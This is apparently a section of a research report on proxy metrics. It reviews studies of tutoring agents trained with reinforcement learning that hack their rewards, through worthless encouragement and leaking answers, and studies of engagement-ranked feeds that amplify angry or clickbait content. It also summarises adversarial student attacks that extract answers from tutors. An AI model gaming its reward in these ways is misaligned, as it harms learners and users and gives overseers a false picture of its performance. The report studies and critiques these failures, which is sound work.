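The evidence about later results is much better for human teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Every section of a core course has the same syllabus and exam, and students must then take more advanced courses however well they did in the first one. In introductory calculus, the professors also marked the exams jointly, so a lenient marker could do little to raise their own students' scores.

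Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's *value added*, meaning the difference the professor made to students' results, both in calculus and in later courses that build on it, such as engineering. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 5% of a standard deviation. In calculus, that was about 0.6% of the points in the course.

Professors who ranked higher for their students' results in calculus tended to rank lower for those students' results in later courses. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked seventh for results in calculus and sixth in student evaluations.

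Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising current results harm, on average, their students' later work. The evidence for harm is weaker than that −0.68 suggests. In their statistical model, the covariance between the two kinds of value added is −0.0004, or a correlation of only about −0.15, and they could not distinguish it from zero. It is safer to conclude that the extra points in calculus did not detectably carry over to later work. If they had carried over in full, the correlation would have been strongly positive.

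Other patterns in the data do suggest harm. Compared with lecturers, associate and full professors scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on value added in calculus and about 0.7 higher on value added in later courses. Students' evaluations rose with value added in calculus and fell with value added in later courses, so a college that promoted staff on evaluations would tend to favour the same kind of teacher as one that used exam results. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced ones may have kept more closely to what it covered.

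In schools, gains from a good teacher seem to fade more often than they reverse. Carrell and West cite one study in which 20% of a teacher's effect on test scores remained a year later, and a study of mathematics in which about half remained after one year and none after two. If only 20% of a gain lasts, a quiz given at the start overstates the lasting benefit fivefold. Such a quiz measures a method's value poorly, but it may still show which of two methods is better.

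### When the scores carry consequences

American states began to judge schools by test results on a large scale in the 1990s. Researchers could check those results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which a sample of pupils in many states also took and which has no consequences for their schools. If children were reading better, their scores should have risen on both tests.

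High scores on Kentucky's state reading test did not show that students had learned. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on that test but fell slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher who studies testing, told the paper that the gains on the state test were "bogus". Researchers call such gains *score inflation*. Two reading tests never cover exactly the same material, which can explain small differences in scores, but it is hard to see how that could produce a sharp rise on one and a decline on the other within two years.

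*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compared trends on state tests and NAEP and found considerable score inflation beyond Kentucky, in several states with quite different testing systems. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) explain that theories of score inflation also predict that the gap between state and national results should open mainly in the early years of a new testing programme. That would fit Kentucky, where the test was new.

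### Students who game the tutor

Students themselves sometimes exploit the measure. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied a program that chooses exercises and feedback according to each student's mastery. It offers hints in stages, and some students keep asking for hints until it gives them the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts a number. Baker and colleagues call this *gaming the system* and distinguish it from cheating because it exploits loopholes without directly breaking any rule.

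The researchers observed 70 students, aged roughly 12 to 14, for 20 seconds at a time during a unit on scatterplots. Gaming took up only 3% of the students' time, and observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. Yet it was the only off-task behavior significantly linked to lower scores on the test afterwards. Chatting took up 11% of their time, but its link to lower scores was weaker and could have been due to chance.

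The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on that test, against 78% for those who never gamed. They had also known far less at the start. When Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 students who began just as low but never gamed, the gap narrowed to 44% against 68%. With so few students, that difference was only marginally significant. Some of these students may have gamed because they already didn't understand the material. If so, stopping them would not by itself have closed the gap.

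*Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, depending on the learning environment. Gaming gets students through the exercises, so it would look like progress in a count of completed problems. An optimiser could raise this count by making hints easier to abuse.

### When a quiz is good enough

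Quizzes are also an effective way to learn. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more, 81% versus 75%. After a week, the students who had tested themselves recalled more, 56% versus 42%. A tutor that quizzes often may therefore be teaching well even if its students' same-day scores are mediocre, and a company that judged it by those scores might remove the quizzes.

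Whether a quiz is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. Choosing a student's next exercise mostly requires a measure of what the student can do now, and a few questions answered without help are usually enough for that. If a program picks the wrong exercise, it can correct the mistake a few minutes later.

When the company is choosing between two versions of the program, it may keep the winner for years, so students should take the test without whatever help they had during practice, and after about as long as the knowledge needs to last. New questions also help. Carrell and West point to a proposal by the economists Barlevy and Neal to pay teachers by results but write entirely new questions for every test, so that nobody could gain by coaching students on the old ones. In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, however, new questions would not have exposed the weakness of massed practice,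 which appeared only on a test after four weeks.

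## What do tutoring systems learn to do when rewarded for scores or engagement?

In nearly all experiments with students so far, people designed the practice and then measured its effects. A tutoring program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the practice itself, and it may find ways to raise its reward that its designers never considered. Researchers mostly study this with simulated students, because a program tries a lot of bad teaching during training.

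### A tutor that learned to encourage

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, built SmartTutor, a simulated Python programming course. It has 27 concepts, from variables to inheritance, and a map of which concepts a student needs before starting others. At each step the tutor picks one of eight actions, such as giving a hint or setting an exercise. The simulated student has a mastery level between 0 and 1 for every concept, and each action changes the student's mastery and engagement.

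One of the eight actions is encouragement. It raises engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action, and teaches nothing.

Olukola and Rahimi compared four agents, each teaching three kinds of student. Struggling students started with a mastery of 0.05 and learned at 0.8 times the normal rate, average students started at 0.15 and learned at the normal rate, and advanced students started at 0.30 and learned at 1.2 times the normal rate. Each agent ran ten sessions of 150 actions with each kind of student, for a total of 4,500 actions per agent and 18,000 overall.

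The engagement-only agent received reward only for engagement, and the mastery-only agent only for mastery. The mixed agent's reward gave a weight of 0.3 to engagement, 0.5 to mastery and 0.2 to whether the action suited the student. The constrained agent had this same mixed reward but also had to follow two rules. The table gives the percentage of its actions that each agent spent on each option:

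| Action | Engagement-only | Mastery-only | Mixed | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 25.8 | 1.9 | 32.6 | 12.2 |
| Explain simply | 16.6 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Give a hint | 26.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Explain in detail | 3.3 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Test knowledge | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Give an example | 20.6 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Set an exercise | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
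| Set a challenge | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 |

The agent rewarded for engagement unsurprisingly encouraged students a lot and rarely set exercises. But the mixed agent, with half its reward weight on mastery, spent nearly a third of its actions on encouragement, which teaches nothing.

The weights are misleading because the simulator rescales everything before it applies them. It multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100, and a typical gain in mastery is only about 0.01. So the mixed agent earns roughly

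encouragement: 0.3 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.72

a typical gain in mastery: 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5

A lesson earns more reward than encouragement only if it raises engagement by about 0.25. (Olukola and Rahimi put encouragement's contribution at 0.24 in their explanation, which leaves out the multiplication by 3.) The agents are also contextual bandits, simple reinforcement learners that estimate each action's immediate reward and don't plan ahead, so nothing leads them to accept a smaller reward now for the sake of later learning.

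Olukola and Rahimi suggest that any weight on engagement above zero may be enough to cause this, but they tried only one set of weights. There is probably a threshold instead, because with a weight of 0.2 on engagement, encouragement would earn 0.48, slightly less than a typical lesson. For a struggling student, whose lessons earn about 0.4, the weight would have to be below about 0.17 for lessons to earn more than encouragement.

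None of this explains why the mixed agent encouraged *more* than the engagement-only agent, whose reward favors encouragement even more strongly. The gap of about 300 actions may be due to chance, since three or four sessions stuck on encouragement would produce it. Sessions did get stuck on a single action in a later experiment with the same reward.

### How much did the students lose?

The engagement-only and mixed agents, which encouraged students most, produced about 30% less learning than the mastery-only agent. Depending on the kind of student, average mastery across the 27 concepts rose over a session by 0.011 to 0.013 with the engagement-only agent, 0.010 to 0.016 with the mixed agent, 0.014 to 0.021 with the mastery-only agent, and 0.013 to 0.022 with the constrained agent.

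All of these gains are tiny. Even the advanced students fully mastered at most one concept in a session, and the struggling students mastered none. The constrained agent's advantage in learning over the other three was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because testing enough differences will make some look significant by chance. The differences in the paper's appendix also don't match the averages in its main results, and some have the opposite sign. The evidence that the agents behaved differently is much better than the evidence that their students learned different amounts.

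There is also no session with an ordinary tutor, such as one that works through a fixed list of lessons. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than some base policy, so without a tutor to serve as that baseline, we can't tell whether the engagement-only agent hacked its reward or was just a less effective tutor than it could have been.

Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that they built the exploit into the simulator. They call encouragement with no teaching value a worst case, and accept that well-timed encouragement may keep a struggling student working in real life. The agent used the exploit even though other goals carried most of the weight in its reward. This result is more useful than the agent's discovery of the exploit, which is unsurprising given that they built in a high-reward action. The simulation can't show how many real products contain such an action.

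### Four constraints and a severity index

The constrained agent's two rules come from a set of four constraints. *Structural safety* forbids teaching a concept until the student has reached a mastery of 0.5 in all its prerequisites. *Behavioural safety* requires a minimum of mental effort. Olukola and Rahimi gave each action a demand score, from 0 for encouragement and 0.2 for a simple explanation up to 0.8 for an exercise and 1 for a challenge, and the average over any ten actions must be at least 0.4.

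They enforced those two during the sessions and checked the other two afterwards in the logs. *Progress safety* requires that, over ten actions, mastery of the concepts the student is ready for rises by at least 0.0023 on average. They chose this threshold so that the mastery-only agent would fail a quarter of the time. *Alignment safety* requires an agent's total reward from engagement to be at most 1.2 times its total from mastery, after both are put on the same scale.

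Their Reward Hacking Severity Index combines an agent's reward with how often it breaks the constraints:

index = (agent's reward / highest reward of any agent) × √((v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3)

where v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the rates at which it violates progress, behavioural and alignment safety. Structural safety drops out because the rule makes violations impossible. An agent gets a high index only if it earns a lot of reward and also breaks the constraints often.

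| Agent | Progress violations | Behavioural violations | Alignment violations | Combined violations | Relative reward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-only | 0.538 | 0.708 | 0.677 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 0.517 | 0.580 | 0.704 | 0.606 | 0.524 | 0.317 |
| Mastery-only | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0.329 | 0.328 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Constrained | 0.214 | 0.058 | 0.345 | 0.237 | 0.433 | 0.102 |

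The main claim is that the two rules cut the index by 68%, from 0.317 to 0.102. Part of this fall is automatic, because the index measures compliance with the behavioural rule, which the constrained agent has to obey. Without that rule in the calculation, the mixed agent scores 0.324 and the constrained agent 0.124, so most of the improvement remains. But the mastery-only agent, which follows no rules, then does best, with 0.093.

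Even the published figures, 0.102 and 0.105, are practically the same, and Olukola and Rahimi found no significant difference between the two agents. When they rescored the sessions with a minimum demand of 0.45 or 0.5, the mastery-only agent did better every time.

The reward half of the index is harder to interpret because each agent's reward seems to be calculated with a different formula. The mastery-only agent's total of 47.5, for example, is almost exactly its mastery gain summed over the 27 concepts and multiplied by 100, while the engagement-only agent's 148.8 consists of engagement points. Dividing one total by the other therefore compares different units. The index halves from 0.645 for the engagement-only agent to 0.317 for the mixed agent, although their combined violations hardly differ (0.645 and 0.606). Almost all of that apparent improvement comes from the mixed agent's smaller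 reward total.

Olukola and Rahimi also removed the rules one at a time. Without the behavioural rule, the index rose to 0.264, and in some sessions the agent mostly repeated one action. It gave a simple explanation 137 times out of 150 in one session and encouraged the student 133 times in another. This is good evidence that the rule does more than improve the score.

Without the structural rule, the index rose to 0.240 and behavioural violations rose from 5.8% to 60.4%, even though the behavioural rule was supposedly still in force. Olukola and Rahimi think the map of concepts had been pushing the agent towards a wider range of actions. They may be right, but it is hard to see how an agent could break a rule 60% of the time while the software was enforcing it. They conclude that the behavioural rule matters most, although the difference between removing it and removing the structural rule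 was not statistically significant.

Simply rewarding mastery works nearly as well as the rules in SmartTutor, but the simulator knows each student's mastery exactly. A real program has to infer it from answers, and the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base showed how much better a student's answers can be than their knowledge.

### A few more quizzes

The tutor in *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) can only teach, quiz or review, and its simulated student never forgets anything. An episode ends when the student reaches the highest of four mastery levels in every concept, or after 100 steps. The tutor loses 1 point for each step, gains 1 for a correct quiz answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one and gains 500 when the student has mastered every concept.

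After training, the agent needed about 25 or 26 steps to finish, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. It chose quizzes 36.1% of the time when it saw only a summary of the student's progress and 38.6% when it saw every concept separately. An even split would be 33.3%. Hallmark calls this a "quiz-dominant" policy and attributes it to the point awarded for each correct answer.

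That label seems too strong for such a small shift. In an episode of 25 steps, 36.1% is about nine quizzes, and an even split would give between eight and nine. The other version gave about ten quizzes, compared with nearly nine under an even split. The fixed cycle set more quizzes than either version, about twelve, because it took longer to finish. Hallmark reports that the shares were stable across ten training runs, so the tilt towards quizzes is probably real, but it amounts to roughly one extra quiz per episode.

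It isn't obviously a bad one either. The agent's task was to reach mastery quickly, which it did, and Roediger and Karpicke found that quizzing helps people remember. Since the simulated student doesn't forget, there is no later test on which the extra quizzes could do harm.

*PedagoReLearn* illustrates how an omission in the simulator carries over into the policy. The purpose of review is to counter forgetting, so an agent trained in a simulator without forgetting cannot learn when to schedule it. Such an agent would be a poor choice for students who need to remember material for an exam. Hallmark similarly attributes the result to what the designer left out, not to a failure of the learning algorithm.

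### Giving the answer away

The tutors in SmartTutor and *PedagoReLearn* can take only a few actions, while a tutor built on a large language model can write any text, including the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another, Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student model attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if another language model, used as a judge, found that the tutor had leaked the answer or helped in an unsuitable way.

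Without the penalty, the tutor's best strategy is to tell the student the answer, because the student then only has to copy it. Suppose that telling leads to 95% correct attempts and that good hints lead to 60% (these numbers are invented). The average reward is then 0.95 for telling and 0.60 for hinting, so the tutor learns to tell. A penalty of 0.2 reduces the reward for telling to 0.75, which is still higher than the reward for hinting. The penalty must be above 0.35 for hinting to be the better choice.

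The results followed that pattern:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Rewarding the tutor only for correct answers tripled the rate at which it gave them away. This is a better example of reward hacking than SmartTutor's encouragement, because nobody planted a worthless action for the tutor to find. Tutors with a low penalty also used shortcuts that almost gave the answer, such as asking the student to work out "2+3=?" when the answer was 5.

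For this reason, *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage more broadly than stating the answer. Leakage also includes giving away the decisive calculation or narrowing the problem so much that the student no longer has to work out the key step. The same words may be appropriate in a worked example that the teacher has approved.

The measure in the table also counts copying, so the 15-point lower score under the strict penalty doesn't show that the student learned less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on different problems, and that they hadn't tried their tutors with real students.

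A tutor could avoid leaking answers by saying nothing, so a low leakage rate isn't enough to show that it teaches well. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model from Google, leaked the answer in 0.9% of conversations in the same tests, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. Training a tutor only to avoid leaks would replace one short proxy measure with another.

### Testing the student on a new problem

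The obvious remedy for copying is to test the student on a problem the tutor hasn't answered. After the conversation in *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) gave their student model a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. They also hid everything the tutor had written, so the student could use only what it had written itself.

The tutor's reward was the student's gain divided by the maximum possible gain. If a student succeeded in 40% of attempts before tutoring and 55% afterwards, the tutor would receive (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. In the full version, a tutor that gave away the solution or stated something false received a fixed penalty instead, however much the student had gained.

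A small tutor trained without that penalty gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with it. The students' gains were almost the same, 0.23 and 0.25.

So the new test removed the advantage of giving the answer away but did nothing to discourage it. The simulated student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the solution or copied it into its own notes. Language models have already learned to answer questions, and Macina and colleagues write that a model doesn't unlearn a behavior that carries no penalty. They ran each version only once, at one model size, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, but the gap between 61% and 31% is large enough that the direction probably wouldn't.

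Training also changed how the tutor taught. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8%, although the reward did not include them. This is encouraging because explaining one's reasoning is a well-established way to learn. But the tutor entirely stopped asking students to work independently. Withdrawing help benefits students over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one, so the reward missed that benefit.

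The choice of simulated student also matters. *StudentSim* (2026) found that a chess tutor rewarded by a model trained to behave like a student did better in a study with people than one rewarded by GPT-5.4 playing a student, and better than one with no reinforcement learning. The comparison was a small proof of concept, but it is a reason for caution about other results in this area, because a tutor trained on a simulated student learns whatever works on that student, which may not work on people.

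### How often do tutors leak answers?

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, measured how often language-model tutors reveal answers to students who only want the answer. They gave the tutors the correct solutions to 240 school mathematics problems and told them not to reveal any. The tutors gave the answer away in 74% of conversations on average when students used the most effective of six ways of pressing for it.

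Language models told to play such a student often solved the problem themselves or started cooperating with the tutor, so Zhao and colleagues trained a model specifically for the part. Tests with cooperative simulated students can therefore make a tutor look safer than it would be in a classroom. Many real students do try to extract answers, as the messages to GPT Base in the Turkish schools showed, though they may be less persistent than a model trained to do it.

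Most of the tutors in that study used fairly old and small models. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues reported leakage rates of 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But their student model wasn't trying to get the answer, so those figures are of little use for estimating how often a determined student could get it.

Comparing leakage rates between studies is risky. Before tutoring training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked the answer in 29% of conversations according to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and in 93% according to Macina and colleagues. The later study used a different judge, allowed longer conversations and counted a tutor as leaking if it left the student with only trivial work. Another of its models leaked in only 17% of conversations before training, but 70% of that model's messages reached the student empty. To interpret a leakage rate, we need to know what counted as a leak,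 who the student was and whether the tutor was teaching at all.

### Trials with real students

Reinforcement learning in education is older than any of these systems. In *Where's the Reward?* (2019), Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the experiments that compared learned teaching policies with other ways of ordering lessons. In more than half of the studies, students did significantly better with the learned policy. Reinforcement learning worked best when researchers constrained it with ideas from the psychology of learning, which fits what happened in SmartTutor.

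The review warns that a badly chosen reward can lead to counterproductive teaching. It offers less evidence on how much the choice of reward matters, because most of the systems optimised the same kind of goal, predicted performance on a later test. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical tutors on different rewards and test both with real students. The recent trials don't make this comparison, but they do show what happens when a tutor optimised for a proxy in simulation teaches real students.

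For *Learning to Prompt* (2026), Chang, Hogan and colleagues worked with a Dutch tutoring company on a system that chose among 20 sets of instructions for a chatbot. One set told the chatbot to coach step by step, and another asked the student to teach the chatbot. The reward came from a language model that checked each conversation for 14 features of good tutoring. With simulated students, the system scored an average of 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's existing instructions.

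In a live A/B test with 359 high-school students in March and April 2026, that advantage disappeared. The new system scored 0.565 on average and the old one 0.569. When the system used the instructions it rated best, 19.1% of conversations led to a practice exercise, compared with 19.6% under the old instructions. A version that chose more randomly reached 28.1%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

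Even the proxy didn't rise in this trial, so it isn't an example of reward hacking, but it is still useful for checking the proxy. Conversations that led to an exercise scored slightly higher than those that didn't (0.599 against 0.560), but a student's motivation could explain both the exercise and the higher score. In the simulations, the tutor averaged 0.733 with motivated students and 0.544 with unmotivated ones, a gap four times as large as the one between the new and old instructions.

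Chang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each student's high-scoring and low-scoring conversations. Students' exercise answers were 76% correct after high-scoring conversations and 70% correct after low-scoring ones, a difference that chance could explain. With only 56 cases, the test was too small to show that the score is useless, but there is no good evidence yet that raising it helps students learn.

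*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a better outcome. The trial was a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

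The algorithm kept an estimate of each student's mastery and learning speed, simulated many sequences of problems, and picked the next problem from the sequence with the highest predicted mastery. At the end of the course, 770 students took a written exam in person, without AI. Those whose problems were picked by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others.

This program optimised estimated mastery, the kind of proxy this report warns about, and real students still learned more. The main reason is probably that it could only choose among four levels of difficulty. It couldn't offer hints, praise students or give away answers, and the chatbot that could wasn't part of the optimisation.

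The estimate was also harder to inflate than a count of correct answers, because Chung and colleagues used a language model to judge how many serious attempts a student had needed and whether the student had asked the chatbot about the concept or only for the solution. A student who got the answer from the chatbot would therefore not look like one who had understood the problem.

Their analysis also suggests that the better results came from students engaging more with the course. In SmartTutor, higher engagement did not mean more learning, because one action raised engagement and taught nothing. The Taipei algorithm had no such action and kept students engaged by giving them problems they could just about solve.

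## What do recommenders learn to do when rewarded for clicks and viewing time?

A recommender is far more likely than the Taipei algorithm to find something that raises its reward without benefiting its users. The Taipei algorithm could choose only among four levels of difficulty, while a recommender chooses among thousands of posts or videos, and many of the people who make them want as much attention as they can get.

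Most platforms use engagement as the main reward because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, it gives the algorithm feedback on every post it shows. A goal such as keeping users for years doesn't help the algorithm decide which post to show one person at a given moment.

### How a feed gets its order

When a user opens the app, the system gathers a set of candidate posts. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

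score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(reply) + ...

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. A video service can likewise rank videos by predicted viewing time.

X, formerly Twitter, released new ranking code on January 19, 2026 (PPC Land, *X exposes algorithm secrets*). The model predicts 15 actions, including clicks, replies and time spent on a post (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). Blocks, mutes and reports count against a post. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, a platform's full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms.

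The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered for 75, according to Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a clear explanation of a new tax rule, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. For an insulting post about people from another city, the chances are 3%, 1% and 2%. Leaving out answered replies, the scores are

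explanation: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.124

insult: 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.565

The insult scores more than four times as high, although the user is less likely to like or retweet it, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as an interested one. This can happen even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

One reason to give replies a high weight is that workshop participants reported that actions which take effort, such as writing a long comment, tend to matter more for keeping users than quick ones do. But nobody has a reliable way to find the weights that keep the most users. Doing so by experiment would take many large, long experiments, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of a reply with differences between people who reply and people who don't.

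After each session, the system records what it showed and how the user responded, and the model learns from these records. Its training data comes largely from posts that earlier versions ranked highly. If it has shown someone fifty political posts and no gardening posts, it can predict that person's response to politics quite well but has to guess about gardening. More use won't correct this gap unless the system sometimes shows posts it expects to do badly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that such an algorithm can keep changing as it collects data, even when no engineer is working on it.

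Engineers also adjust the ranking through A/B tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### Where clickbait comes in

People decide whether to click after seeing only a headline or a thumbnail. A model that predicts clicks therefore learns which headlines and thumbnails get clicked, and learns about the content only to the extent that it correlates with them.

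Suppose 10% of the people who see a video with a lurid thumbnail click on it, and those who click watch for half a minute on average. A plainer video gets clicks from 4%, who watch for five minutes on average. Ranking by clicks puts the lurid video first, but ranking by expected viewing time puts the plainer one first, because it averages 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 minutes per person who sees it, compared with 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 minutes for the lurid one.

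According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranked videos by click rate until 2012, and clickbait thumbnails became very common. YouTube then gave weight to viewing time as well. Cunningham and colleagues, citing YouTube's own account, report that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run.

A recommender can also increase viewing time without helping the user, for example by suggesting a string of confusing tutorials that keeps them watching. TikTok's recommender gives a lot of weight to whether users watch a video to the end, which favours videos that are easy to finish. This may be part of the reason videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the app after it dropped its limit on length.

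It is hard to establish that engaging content is worse in general. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely to rate the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to rate them bad for it. But a feed that ranks by both engagement and quality can by itself produce a negative relationship between the two. Dull posts get into the feed only if their quality is high, and low-quality posts only if they are very engaging, so engagement and quality will look opposed among the posts that users see even if they are unrelated among all posts. Many workshop participants were aware of this problem and still believed that the negative relationship was real and often large.

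### Four experiments that changed direction

Experiments that change the ranking for randomly chosen users avoid this selection problem. In four of them, the early and late effects had opposite signs:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Overall activity lower after 2 years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Viewing time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Viewing time recovered by 3 months and rose above the holdout |
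| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after 1 year |
| Bing made its search results worse | More queries per session from day 1 | Fewer sessions per user, significant after almost 2 weeks |

Facebook's quality terms pushed down posts that its systems identified as low-quality. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads, had the biggest effect. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the terms were reducing activity on Facebook. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues cite the book but don't give the size of the result.

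YouTube made the opposite change and saw the opposite pattern. Its 0.5% loss was small, but a company that earns money from viewing time could easily have cancelled the change because of it.

Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of the effects in Facebook's notification experiment but no percentages. A result from Instagram suggests why sending fewer notifications need not reduce use. Suppose someone who opens the app every day has a 60% chance of tapping a notification, and someone who rarely opens it has a 20% chance. A system that predicts taps will favour the daily user, who would have opened the app anyway. Instagram instead sent notifications to the people whose activity they would increase most. Meta's *Instagram notification management machine learning* (2022) reports that this substantially cut the number of notifications with no decline in engagement.

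The Bing experiment is the most informative of the four because the researchers knew which version was worse. For 47 days in early 2011, they gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, weaker ranking algorithm and the rest the usual one (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). For the search "yahoo email", the weaker algorithm put Yahoo's general homepage first, followed by an eHow page and a Wikipedia page.

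On the first day, users shown the worse results made over 2% more distinct queries per session, a clearly significant increase, because they were rewording searches that had failed. Sessions per user also rose for three days, but not significantly, and then began to fall. Anyone who counted queries and stopped the test after a week would have picked the worse algorithm.

Many users never saw a bad result, because the top few results often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 10,000 people who, after the third week, made one of some 450 badly affected searches for the first time. Over the next few days, those with the weaker algorithm had 5% fewer sessions than those with the usual one, and the gap later reached 20% on the worst days. The share of their searches that looked for a known site, such as "facebook", rose by about a quarter. They seem to have kept using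 the search engine for easy tasks and taken the hard ones elsewhere.

The share of searches that ended with a user staying on a result for more than 30 seconds was a better short-term measure, because it fell as soon as the results got worse. The Bing team could have spotted the damage on the first day if it had tracked this share instead of the number of queries.

All four experiments measured later use of the product, and none measured whether users were better off. They are good evidence that early activity can mislead a company about later activity. They aren't typical, though, because people who run such experiments at large platforms regard sign reversals as rare.

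### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Another way to study a ranking is to ask users about the posts it picks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

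The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

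The researchers also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets picked by the ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Whether this is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on which tweets we count. If the target outcome is what users say they want and the chronological feed is the base policy, the ranking did slightly better than the base policy overall, so it doesn't meet the definition. It did worse on political tweets, which is the pattern the definition describes.

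The audit covered only a short period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The ranking also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues tested, so their figures may not apply to its present feed.

Later experiments changed what people see instead of only asking about it. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a field experiment in which lowering the toxicity of people's feeds reduced their daily time on Facebook by about 9%. Northwestern's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.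 The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The experiments differ too much to combine their numbers, but they suggest that toxic posts can hold people's attention without adding much to their enjoyment.

### Creators respond to the ranking

In Facebook's experiment, users whose feeds lacked the quality terms still saw posts by creators who were writing for feeds that had them. If Facebook had removed the terms for all its users, creators would have had more reason to produce clickbait, and the damage might have been greater. Experiments on a small share of users can't measure this effect.

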